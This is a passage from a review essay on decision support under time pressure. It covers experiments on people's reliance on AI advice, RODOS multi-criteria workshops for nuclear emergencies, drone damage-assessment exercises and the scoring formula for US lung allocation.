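In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave online workers logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without countdown clocks. They earned 1 point for the best medicine and half a point for a second-best one. The table leaves out a group that received a mixture of the three conditions.

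| AI advice | Average score, no clock | Average score, clock | Faulty advice followed, no clock | Faulty advice followed, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure made people follow faulty advice more often when they saw the advice before making their own decision. Their scores hardly fell, though, because the AI also kept them from making hurried mistakes. Scores fell much more among people without AI. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between timed and untimed puzzles and found no significant increase in how often they followed faulty advice under time pressure. People who had worked under a time limit kept working fast after it was removed.

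In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half the images had a 10-second time limit. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance averaged 0.48 without the limit and 0.54 with it.

Participants reversed a correct judgement when the AI's advice was wrong in 19 of 280 estimates (7%), both with and without the deadline. The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used for DNA sequencing. The average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the deadline and 19 without it, but each average comes from only 19 cases.

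The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But an expert's estimates can vary between sessions even without AI advice, so the AI may not have caused all the reversals. AI help reduced the average error, but it also changed which judgements were correct, which matters for any decision with a threshold: 38 correct judgements became wrong after wrong advice, while only 29 wrong ones became right after correct advice.

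Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw a simulated system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 17.7% of cases after 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10, partly because their first answers were worse after a shorter look. The system's mistakes didn't do significantly more harm when viewing was shorter, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

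*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw the AI's prediction before deciding. They disagreed with 48% of wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds, and with 67% when they had 25. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* contrasts this experiment with work by Cao and colleagues, in which people decided first and extra time made them more willing to accept the AI's advice. In both cases, hurried people tended to stay with the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own.

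*Offloading Score* (2026) reports robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools, while Rosbach and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. In the experiments in this section, deadlines made people rely more on AI, but only lay people who saw the advice first clearly accepted more of its errors.

Near a threshold, a small rise in reliance can change the decision. Suppose the mayor's own estimate of the chance of a flood is 30%, and the model's is 68%. With a reliance of 0.48, her final estimate is 48.2% and she stages the buses, but with a reliance of 0.54, it is 50.5% and she evacuates.

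### Forecasts, recommendations and reasons

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 trauma clinicians on 12 simulated cases. For each case, the clinicians listened to a spoken report, which averaged 91 seconds, and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases they had no AI support, in some they saw organised patient information, and in the rest they saw the same information followed by a risk estimate and recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong.

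With AI information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times the odds without AI (0.79 to 1.98), which was not a statistically significant increase. The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either.

The recommendations probably do not explain the whole gain. In about a third of the decisions, clinicians had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Final answers chosen while the report was still playing were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone, although the displays were the same up to that point. Later corrections raised the 64% figure by removing some wrong early answers, but clinicians switched from a wrong to a right answer after a correct recommendation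 only 15 times. Chance or differences between cases may explain some of the gap.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) studied a choice closer to the flood town's. In a flight simulator, 32 airline pilots chose where to divert in three emergencies. Every pilot had a table comparing airports on criteria such as weather, runway, fuel and travel time, much like a performance table. One group had only the table, and a second also saw recommended airports. A third had "continuous support", which let them use the table during normal flight and highlighted possible problems in yellow and red. A fourth had both the recommendations and the continuous support.

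In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the system recommended Hanover. It did not account for the other diverted planes that would soon fill Hanover. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering this.

| Support | Pilots who missed the problem |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the increase with recommendations was significant, and with eight pilots in each group its size is very uncertain. The scenario had no time pressure, so it can't show the effect of a deadline. But it does show how a recommendation can distract people from a criterion that the table leaves out, such as the chemical works on the flood town's only road.

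Highlighting can also influence people. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they thought the runway was fine. An official might react the same way to a red cell showing 30,000 person-days of disruption. Whoever chose the cut-off for red would then have influenced the decision without setting any of the criteria weights.

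A third form of help gives reasons for and against each option without recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this evaluative AI and gives the example of a system that lists several possible skin conditions with evidence for and against each. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) still presents it mainly as a research agenda, and no experiment described here tests it under a deadline. In the flood town, the performance table already provides some of these reasons. At a flood probability of 0.45, it shows that evacuation is best on deaths and worst on disruption.

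Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice gives some protection against misleading advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes an experiment that showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's answer. Participants kept 84% of their correct answers when wrong advice contradicted them, but also kept 41% of their wrong answers when correct advice did. Overall performance was not significantly better than with the other way of presenting advice.

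Deciding before seeing the advice also takes longer. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people took 55 seconds when they had to answer first and 41 seconds when they saw the advice first. The extra 14 seconds could matter to a trauma team, but a mayor with an hour has time to write down a provisional choice before looking at the ranking.

A forecaster and a model could estimate the flood probability separately, and a formula could then combine their estimates. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements improves accuracy more than showing people the AI's advice. The formula would still need to account for any gauge readings that both used.

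### Using stated probabilities in a hurry

Hua and colleagues told participants that the face-matching system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants could have reached that accuracy by adopting all its answers, but they averaged 77.6% after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and 79.8% after 10. Even when they were "definitely" sure of their first answer, they were right only 74% of the time, while the system was right on 93% of the same pairs. They therefore made poor use of the stated accuracy whether or not they were hurried. Nobody had told them their own accuracy, which would have helped them decide when to defer to the system.

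A flood forecast is harder to use because the right response depends on the consequences as well as the probability. *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation* describes an experiment in which the likelihood of a disaster changed. The researchers presented likelihoods because earlier work had found that people decide more accurately with likelihoods than with probabilities. *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* covers choices between gambles, with the probabilities stated in one experiment and learned by sampling in another. Choices like these can show whether time pressure changes people's willingness to take risks, but not whether a hurried official would correctly treat a 45% flood forecast differently from a 52% one.

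Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier research is more encouraging. It finds that showing a model's confidence has repeatedly helped people rely on the model more appropriately, provided the confidence is well calibrated. Domfeh and Dancy report that Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the AI was less confident, which improved accuracy when combined with explanations.

The flood town could use its thresholds in a similar way. A computer could compare each forecast with 0.486 and alert the mayor when the two are close, so that she spends her limited time on the difficult cases.

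### Scores, unaided judgement and simple rules

There is less evidence on whether an explicit scoring method improves choices. In experiments with everyday decisions, such as ranking coffee shops to win a voucher for the best-rated one, people who changed their ranking tended to follow the method's result. The researchers took this as a sign that the method was useful. But agreement with the method doesn't show that the new ranking was better, and in an experiment with AI advice, the same behaviour could count as overreliance. Another experiment found that the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) mostly reproduced the rankings people already had.

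Roszkowska, Filipowicz-Chomko and Wachowicz had 1,477 Polish university students use several decision methods. The students found TOPSIS the simplest and fastest, and AHP the most work. The work AHP takes is a reason to make its pairwise comparisons before an emergency, but how easy a method is to use doesn't show how good the final choice is.

No experiment appears to have combined an AI forecast, an explicit multi-criteria score and a short deadline. None of the experiments here compares such a score with both unaided judgement and a simple rule when time is short. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but their pilots had no explicit weights or probabilities like those in a flood forecast, and urgency varied only because the emergencies differed.

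Researchers could ask trained officials to state their weights in advance, then randomly vary how much time and help each official receives. Since no choice is right for everyone, they could measure how often each official's choices matched that official's own weights. They could then ask officials who departed from their weights whether they had noticed something the table left out, which would help separate good reasons from mistakes.

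The simple rule would be hard to beat. Suppose the flood town's rule is to evacuate when the forecast probability is above 50% and otherwise stage the buses. With a weight of 0.8 on lives, the full score leads to a different choice only between 48.6% and 50%, or below 3.3%, where staying in place is best. If only the forecast changes, calculating the score on the night adds little. The analysis is mainly useful beforehand, to help officials decide where the cut-off should be.

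That advantage disappears if the consequences change. If damage to the road raises expected deaths from evacuation from 1 to 2, the score for evacuating falls to 0.80 and the threshold rises to about 63%. An official still using the 50% rule would evacuate at probabilities between 50% and about 63%, when the updated score does not favor it.

### Experts who recognise what to do

A deeper objection is that experienced commanders don't compare options this way. *DARE*, by Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, summarises research on naturalistic decision making, the study of experts in real, time-pressured situations. According to this research, experts recognise a familiar pattern and mentally simulate what would happen, without systematically comparing the alternatives. A fire commander who recognises a dangerous roof can order everyone out without scoring three plans, and asking for scores could delay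 the order until it is too late.

The pilots behaved partly like this. In the most urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack, many looked only at the first airport in the table and checked whether it would work. All but one of the pilots chose Casablanca, the nearest airport. Pilots with only the plain table decided about as quickly as those with recommendations or continuous support. When Hamburg closed and there was no hurry, pilots relied more on options they had thought of themselves.

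Recognition can also fail. In Mastrianni and colleagues' study, clinicians often answered before hearing all the information. Without AI support, they were right only about 56% of the time, whether they settled on an answer early or late. Many of the cases were borderline, so this is not a typical success rate. A pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study said that gut decisions made under time pressure "are often not the best decisions".

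Recognising a workable action also doesn't settle questions of value. All three of the flood town's options could be workable, and the fire chief can't learn from moving buses how much disruption residents would accept to prevent a death. A mayor may have seen too few floods to have learned useful patterns.

Advocates of MCDA reply that officials can set the weights beforehand, so that only the facts need updating. The experiment with pilots provides indirect evidence that preparation helps. Some pilots with continuous support planned where they would go in an emergency before one happened. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.073).

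Preparation helped less in the other scenarios. Pilots took several minutes to handle the engine failure, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier plan was out of date. When Hamburg closed, pilots who had prepared for an urgent landing needed a convenient airport instead. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara argue more broadly that MCDA tools assume people can specify criteria and trade-offs in advance, even though priorities may change during a decision.

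The two approaches can be combined. The fire chief proposes an action from experience, and a computer compares it with the alternatives using the agreed weights. If the chief proposes staging the buses at a flood probability of 0.6, the computer can show that evacuation scores better by the equivalent of 8,000 person-days. The chief can then explain what the score leaves out, such as a blocked road, or reconsider. This would keep expert judgement and make disagreements visible, but it too needs testing under a deadline.

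### What laboratory tasks leave out

Online workers can't substitute for trained officials in these experiments. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Experience also seems to offer some protection against wrong advice, though a mayor with years in office may still be new to floods. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, in which wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

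The stakes in a laboratory are low. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more at stake tended to take longer and to defer more to incorrect AI, so low-stakes tasks may underestimate this deference. A countdown of a few seconds also doesn't reproduce the pressure of a night of phone calls and tired colleagues. Rosbach and colleagues point out that clinicians usually feel hurried because they have too many cases, not because of a time limit.

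Training could also change the results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in one human-AI meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked ways of helping people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Combining people and AI tended to work better in the studies that gave this feedback. Most laboratory participants had no chance to practise with feedback, but officials could do so in advance.

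Officials also have to answer for their choices. Some clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' study worried that ignoring a recommendation could cause distrust in their team or lead to legal trouble. An online worker choosing medicine for an alien faces neither risk, and the task has a best answer. Performance on it is therefore weak evidence of how an official would weigh deaths against disruption when accountable to the people affected.

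## Exercises with emergency officials

Emergency exercises involve the people who would have to act in a real disaster, which laboratory experiments rarely do. Organisers can learn whether officials understand the method and what they think is missing from it, but not what the chosen plan would have achieved, because the disaster is invented. The most complete record of exercises that combine forecasts with MCDA comes from nuclear safety.

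### A system built after Chernobyl

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, authorities across Europe reacted inconsistently and often ineffectively, according to *JRodos* (2017), a guide from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The European Commission then funded RODOS, the Real-time On-line Decision Support system, partly so that officials in different countries would work from consistent information. Its developers released a rewritten version, JRodos, in 2009.

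The two groups of RODOS modules mentioned earlier are its analysing subsystem, which forecasts contamination, and its countermeasure subsystem, which estimates what each measure would achieve. A third subsystem, for evaluation, ranks strategies using weights that the decision makers supply. In 2003 the developers adopted Web-HIPRE, a general MCDA program from Helsinki University of Technology, as the evaluation subsystem.

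RODOS divides the work almost exactly as is now proposed for AI, but its forecasts come from physical models. These calculate how wind carries and dilutes a radioactive cloud, how rain brings it down onto fields, and how much ends up in milk. RODOS is therefore a precedent for this division of labour, but experience with it can't show how well a machine-learning model would forecast or how officials would react to one.

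In the first hours, officials mainly use the forecasting part. As Hiete and colleagues explain, the system simulates the spread of the cloud many times with different wind directions and release sizes. It then colours a map by the probability that the dose in each place will exceed a set level, such as the level at which people should stay indoors. The example map has only six colour levels so that hurried officials can understand it.

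### Eight strategies for contaminated milk

Geldermann and colleagues describe a workshop in Freiburg, organised with Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection. The 18 participants included officials and politicians from regional, state and federal authorities. In the workshop's fictitious accident, the authorities had already evacuated the area nearest the power plant, told people farther out to shelter and given iodine tablets to children. The group had to choose among eight agricultural strategies, with milk as the test case.

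The participants picked criteria from a list in RODOS and added their own on cards. The resulting performance table had 15 criteria and therefore 120 cells. RODOS calculated 80 of them, and the participants estimated the other 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Here are some of the figures for four of the strategies:

| Criterion | Source | Dispose of milk | Process milk | Move cows at once | Move cows later |
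|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective dose avoided (person-sieverts) | RODOS | 12,000 | 1,757 | 6,195 | 1,580 |
| Food above the limit (million kg) | RODOS | 112 | 16 | 49 | 83 |
| Area affected (km²) | RODOS | 2,640 | 1,787 | 179 | 2,640 |
| Workers needed | RODOS | 0 | 0 | 658 | 532 |
| Acceptance by the public | Participants | 100 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Acceptance by affected producers | Participants | 20 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
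| Acceptance by trade and industry | Participants | 40 | 5 | 80 | 80 |

Collective dose is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. "Moving cows" means taking them off contaminated feed and giving them clean feed.

The group sorted the criteria under four headings and used swing weighting to compare them. Acceptance received the highest weight, because the participants thought later measures would depend on public trust. Impact, which covered area, contaminated food and costs, came second. Radiological effectiveness came last. The law already kept milk above the limit off the market. RODOS had also calculated doses as if people drank only local milk, so the participants thought the highest doses were very unlikely to occur.

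Moving the cows at once ranked first and disposal second. The weight on acceptance could change by about 26% before another strategy ranked first, and if it fell further, that strategy was processing the milk. The 26% probably means percentage points, since the program's graph runs from 0 to 100%. Geldermann and colleagues don't report the weight on acceptance, but they give 11.54% for radiological effectiveness, which matches 30 points out of 260. Acceptance, with 100 points, would then have had a weight of about 38%, and moving the cows would have stayed first until that weight fell to about 12%.

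So the result didn't depend on a precise weight for acceptance. It may have depended on the acceptance ratings, which this check didn't vary. The participants, most of whom worked for public authorities, estimated all of these ratings during the exercise. Whether residents will accept a measure is a question of fact, and a survey might have given a different answer from the officials' 80 out of 100. The elaborate dose calculations informed the criterion with the lowest weight, so a better dose model would probably have changed the ranking less than asking a few dairy farmers about the measures.

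The table also had one row for the collective dose that each strategy avoided and another for the dose that people would still receive. The two add up to roughly 12,700 person-sieverts for every strategy, so the second row adds almost no information. This did little harm here because both rows belonged to the group with the lowest weight.

### How the software wrote its reports

Senior decision makers usually don't operate RODOS themselves, so its developers added a module that explains the ranking in English. The module selects the facts a report needs, puts them in a fixed order, and inserts names and numbers into prepared sentences, without using a language model.

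In a comparative report on disposal and moving the cows, the module identified the main reason for preferring disposal by subtracting one strategy's value from the other's on each criterion and taking the largest difference in favour of disposal. That reason was resources, since disposal needed no extra workers. According to the report, impact and some less important factors together outweighed this advantage.

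The module chooses its adjectives by comparing a strategy's score with the average for all the strategies. The user sets how far above the average a score must be to count as "very good", or below it to count as "very poor". The wording therefore depends on which other strategies are in the table. In an example sentence from Geldermann and colleagues, moving the cows at once is "very poor" at reducing the dose to an adult, although it ranks fourth of eight in the published figures. Disposal avoids so much more of the dose than any other strategy that it pulls up the average. Without disposal in the table, moving the cows would be slightly above average.

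The sensitivity report describes a graph in words, giving a criterion's current weight, how far that weight can move, and what the scores would be at other weights. For the flood town at a flood probability of 0.3, it could state that staging the buses stays first unless the weight on lives rises from 0.8 to about 0.97. Staging would also lose first place if late evacuation led to more than about 8.3 deaths in a flood, instead of the estimated 4. A report about weights would not show this, so it could make staging's lead look more secure than it is.

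Participants generally found the workshop useful for training and thought that the analysis made the decision more transparent. Many singled out the sensitivity analysis and the written reports, which also leave a record of the reasoning. Their answers are good evidence that officials can follow the method, but much weaker evidence that the group chose well, because the questionnaire asked for opinions and no second group worked through the same accident without the software.

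### The cows could not wait

Geldermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not handle uncertainty explicitly, so participants could only test how the ranking responded to different inputs. Hiete and colleagues describe a later version that repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from ranges for both the data and the weights. In an example with the same eight strategies, moving the cows at once came first in 77% of the runs and disposal in the other 23%. These percentages depend on the ranges entered, so they are not the probability that a strategy is best.

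The method also compared the strategies as if officials would choose among them at a single moment. Geldermann and colleagues point out that officials must decide about the cows immediately but can discuss processing the milk later. Hiete and colleagues define moving the cows "at once" as bringing them into the stable before the release. In the Freiburg scenario, the release began four hours after the accident, so the deadline for the winning strategy would have passed long before anyone could convene a workshop. Starting the strategy two days after the release would have avoided only a quarter as much collective dose.

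One suggested remedy is to add flexibility as a criterion, so that options that leave more choices open score higher. Hiete and colleagues show that this can favor the wrong option. Suppose option A permits only one next step, while option B permits two. If A followed by its next step gives a better result than B followed by either of its next steps, A is the better choice despite being less flexible. A proper analysis has to evaluate whole sequences of steps, which they still regarded as a subject for research in 2010.

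The most urgent measures, which were evacuation, sheltering and iodine tablets, were not ranked. They depended mainly on the forecast of the radioactive plume, and in the Freiburg scenario they had already been taken. The flood town's mayor faces a similarly urgent choice, so the German workshop is evidence about a slower kind of decision.

### The Finnish workshops

Finland's radiation authority, STUK, trained many of the people who ran these workshops. According to *Information Requirements and Countermeasure Evaluation Techniques in Nuclear Emergency Management* (2005), the final report of the European project EVATECH, experts from seven countries attended a seminar in Finland in May 2003. They then held nine national workshops on cleaning up contaminated towns between November 2003 and May 2004.

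*Facilitated Workshop* (Sinkko, Ammann and colleagues, 2008) describes the Finnish method. The workshop takes one day and has no more than about 20 participants, who must stay all day and may not use mobile phones. It has four stages of about an hour and a half each: an introduction, agreement on options and criteria, weighting, and discussion of the results. The facilitator should come from outside the radiation protection community and should not comment on the substance. RODOS calculates the consequences it can, and the participants assess the rest, such as anxiety and social disruption.

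The German group settled on one set of weights. In the Finnish method, two or three people from the same interest group can also share a computer and enter their own weights, and the facilitator then projects each group's ranking. This seems better for contested decisions, because a single agreed set of weights can produce a stable ranking even when half the participants would have chosen something else.

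The Finnish method also takes more account of attitudes to risk, at least in principle. Sinkko and colleagues suggest asking participants to imagine a release that will happen at an unknown time. Sheltering the town would lead to 10 cancer cases for certain. Evacuating would prevent almost all cases if everyone left in time, but would lead to 20 if they didn't. Participants then say how likely success would have to be for them to choose evacuation. Someone who cared only about the average would answer 50%. Someone who answered 70% would be more cautious, since they would evacuate only if it led to an average of 6 cases or fewer. Such questions are hard to answer, and Sinkko and colleagues note that average outcomes usually produce the correct ranking anyway.

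Sinkko and colleagues also recommend MCDA for planning evacuation and sheltering before any accident, whereas Hiete and colleagues limit it to the later phases. Sinkko and colleagues suggest replacing some conventional exercises with facilitated workshops. The European workshops produced quite similar criteria, and the weights were comparable when the imagined contamination was similar. A few workshops might therefore be enough to prepare for many different accidents.

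That would suit the flood town, which needs its weights before the river rises. But the weights changed with the level of contamination, so the town should keep the same exchange rate and recalculate the weights for each size of flood.

### Newer panels and real accidents

JRodos has replaced Web-HIPRE with a newer MCDA tool that accepts probability distributions as well as single figures. van Asselt and colleagues tested it in the Dutch and Slovak exercises on cleaning up a contaminated town. With equal weights, the Dutch panel's two best strategies were those that produced little waste and did not move residents out. The panel then gave health and social acceptance three times the weight of the other criteria, and the same two strategies still led. In a later check, a strategy that replaced roofs and removed soil ranked first only when health alone had half the total weight.

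These weights are hard to interpret. To save time, the panels assigned percentages directly instead of using swing weighting, so nobody had to state how much money they would spend to prevent a cancer death. The costs also included cancer treatment, although fatal cancers already counted under health. Sinkko and colleagues had advised leaving treatment out to avoid counting the same harm twice.

Van Asselt and colleagues also doubled the criteria values and found that the results changed little, which they took as a sign of robustness. It's unclear whether they doubled a criterion's value for a single strategy or for every strategy. Doubling it for every strategy would not change the results, because the tool rescales each criterion from its lowest to its highest value.

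The exercises were most useful for exposing misunderstandings. When the Dutch participants rated the first subjective criterion, some turned out not to have fully understood the scale or even the strategies. The panels also noticed that the health criterion counted fatal cancers but not the psychological effects of an accident, which had been serious among people evacuated from Fukushima. Duranova, van Asselt and colleagues (2020) found the discussion more valuable than the ranking. They report in *MCDA stakeholder workshops* that participants sometimes had completely different ideas of what "acceptance" or "protection of people" meant, and that some worried the tool could oversimplify the decision and inspire too much trust in one strategy.

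An exercise can uncover such problems before they affect anyone, but it can't show that the tool leads to fewer cancers or a faster recovery. If organisers gave the same scenario to several panels, some with the tool and some without, they could learn whether the tool changed their decisions. To judge which decision was better, organisers would still have to rely on simulated consequences, often from the same models that produced the figures in the table.

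There appears to be no published case of officials using the MCDA part of RODOS to choose a strategy in a real accident. By 2017, more than 20 institutions in 16 countries were running JRodos, but KIT describes the ranking software as an add-on for the recovery phase. Sinkko and colleagues list the International Chernobyl Project of 1991 among earlier applications of MCDA, but that project predates RODOS's adoption of Web-HIPRE. The Dutch and Slovak panels seem to be the latest exercises with detailed published results, and Duranova and colleagues still recommended wider use in exercises.

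Officials may not act in a real emergency as they did in rehearsal. According to a presentation from NERIS (2012), a European network for nuclear emergency preparedness, urgent recommendations in Japanese exercises were based on real-time computer predictions of radiation doses. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government instead ordered evacuation and sheltering based on conditions at the plant. The presentation also cites international guidance that there is no time for detailed dose assessments before urgent action, so authorities should set the criteria in advance. Japan used different software from RODOS, but European officials could face the same problem.

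### Drone images in Florida

Exercises in the United States have tested machine learning more directly, though without MCDA. Thomas Manzini, a doctoral researcher at Texas A&M University, helped develop CLARKE, a system that labels damage to buildings and roads in drone images. He also held tabletop exercises with emergency managers in Florida, in which they talked through an imagined emergency. The managers were open to working with 50% accuracy if the information came within a day, according to *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, an article on Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions website.

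The article doesn't explain what counted as accurate, and the value of 50% accuracy depends on that. If a system labels roads "passable" or "blocked" and is right half the time in both cases, its labels contain no information, and officials should ignore them. With four levels of damage, 50% is better than guessing. It also matters how officials use the labels, because a wrong one might waste an inspector's hour or send evacuees towards a missing bridge. The managers stated a preference in a discussion, which shows what they would be willing to use, not that using it would improve the response. A town with six hours' warning also couldn't wait a day for results.

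Other evidence also suggests that speed and convenience matter more to these users than accuracy. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that Manzini's team trained 91 practitioners to use the building assessment system, and that only one of the practitioners' questions was about how well the model had performed in tests. They mostly wanted its output to fit their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, 9 expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, 11 answered "maybe" and 1 answered "no".

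*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale exercise in May 2026. Drone teams in Florida and Missouri photographed real places and sent the images to a central unit in Tallahassee. The CLARKE model scored 0.834 on assessing building damage, using a measure that equals accuracy when each building gets one label. But only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so labelling every building "no damage" would have scored about 0.90. Manzini and colleagues call the building assessment mature, but conclude that exercises are a weak test of such a model because the images contain no disaster damage.

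The exercise was more useful for revealing faults in CLARKE, which labelled 35% of the road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5%. Some lines on the road map didn't match the roads in the images, and shadows and dark tar also caused errors. In the flood town, such an error could rule out evacuation while the road was still open. A trained data manager is supposed to check the labels before emergency managers see them, but checking takes time.

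The exercise also showed that most of the delay came from uploading the images. CLARKE took about three and a half minutes to assess the buildings and roads in a set of images, but the upload took roughly an hour, even with the wireless networks intact, and they might not be after a hurricane. Manzini and colleagues therefore recommend running the model on computers that the drone teams carry, although someone who understands machine learning would still need to check the results.

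## A system in use: allocating donor lungs

The U.S. system for allocating donor lungs is in daily use, so it can show how a ranking affects people's lives, which exercises can't. When lungs become available, a computer ranks the compatible patients on the national waiting list. It uses published weights to combine other criteria with predictions of how long each patient would live with and without a transplant. There are not enough lungs for everyone on the list. In 2024, 3,710 people joined it, and nearly 1,000 were still waiting after that year's transplants, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*.

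The ranking comes from the lung composite allocation score, which *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score on Lung Transplant Waitlist and Post-Transplant* dates to 9 March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the policy, overseen by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The predictions come from conventional statistical models of survival, not modern machine learning, so the case is more a test of separating predictions from weights than a test of AI.

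### From predictions to a score

The score needs two predictions for each patient. One is how many of the next 365 days the patient would live without a transplant, and the other is how many of the 1,826 days (five years) after a transplant. The official guide from HRSA explains how to calculate both. The calculation starts with the survival curve of a reference patient and adjusts it:

$$S_i(t) = S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta_1 X_{1i} + \beta_2 X_{2i} + \dots)}$$

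Here $S_0(t)$ is the reference patient's chance of being alive on day $t$, each $X$ is a characteristic of patient $i$, and each $\beta$ is the effect of that characteristic. Adding up patient $i$'s chances for every day gives the expected number of days alive.

One of the guide's examples is a 51-year-old with emphysema. Age adds 1.44 to the sum in the exponent, and walking 800 feet in six minutes subtracts 0.80. The other characteristics bring the sum to 1.12, and $e^{1.12}$ is about 3.06. If the reference patient had a 99% chance of being alive on a given day, this patient's chance would be $0.99^{3.06}$, or about 97%.

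These forecasts already contain some policy choices. When a test result is missing, the software sometimes fills in a healthy value and sometimes the value "least beneficial" to the patient. Children under 12 get fixed points instead of individual predictions.

Each prediction then becomes a rating from 0 to 1. For survival after a transplant, the rating is a straight line. For survival on the waiting list it is a curve, where $d$ is the expected number of days:

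$$r = \frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}$$

The curve magnifies differences among the patients likely to die soonest. The other criteria have their own ratings, and the score is a weighted sum like the flood town's, except that the weights add up to about 100.

Ruth and Sam are two invented adults who could both receive lungs from the same donor with blood type O. Neither has antibodies that would rule out donors, and a quarter of donors are the wrong size for each of them.

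| Criterion | Weight | Ruth | Points | Sam | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 23.61 | 100 days | 9.20 | 250 days | 1.73 |
| Post-transplant survival | 23.61 | 1,100 days | 14.22 | 1,300 days | 16.81 |
| Under 18 when listed | 18.89 | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 15.00 | 600 nautical miles | 9.75 | 100 nautical miles | 13.20 |
| Blood type | 4.72 | A | 0.29 | B | 2.11 |
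| Antibodies | 4.72 | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Height | 4.72 | 25% of donors unsuitable | 0.10 | 25% of donors unsuitable | 0.10 |
| Earlier living donation | 4.72 | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 33.6 | | 34.0 |

Placement efficiency depends on the distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's. Its rating stays at 0.85 or higher up to 400 nautical miles, then drops to 0.25 at 1,000. Patients also get points if few donors suit them because of their blood type, antibodies or height.

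Sam gets the first offer, although Ruth would probably die much sooner without a transplant. A 15-year-old who otherwise matched Sam would score 52.8 and rank ahead of both.

How much a day or a mile counts depends on the shapes of the rating curves as well as the weights. The two survival criteria have equal weights, but for Ruth, one fewer expected day on the waiting list adds as many points as seven extra days after a transplant. For Sam, it adds as many points as two extra days. One fewer day for Ruth also offsets about 90 nautical miles if her hospital is between 250 and 400 miles away, but only 6 if it is between 400 and 1,000 miles away.

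### Choosing the weights

Under the previous rules, patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital ranked ahead of everyone farther away. Within each group, the lung allocation score, a formula introduced in 2005, ranked most patients by their predicted one-year survival with and without a transplant, giving twice the weight to survival without one. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, point out that a desperately ill patient with a score of 90 who was 251 miles away ranked below a patient with a score of 30 who was within the 250-mile limit.

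To find the weights those rules implied, Stewart and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to 6,466 rankings for adult donors from 2018. Being 143 nautical miles closer counted as much as 25 extra points on the lung allocation score. Distance had 81% of the total weight, but that figure depends on the length of the distance scale, which ran to 4,415 nautical miles, much farther than lungs normally travel. If the scale had stopped at 1,000 miles, the same estimates would have given distance about 48%.

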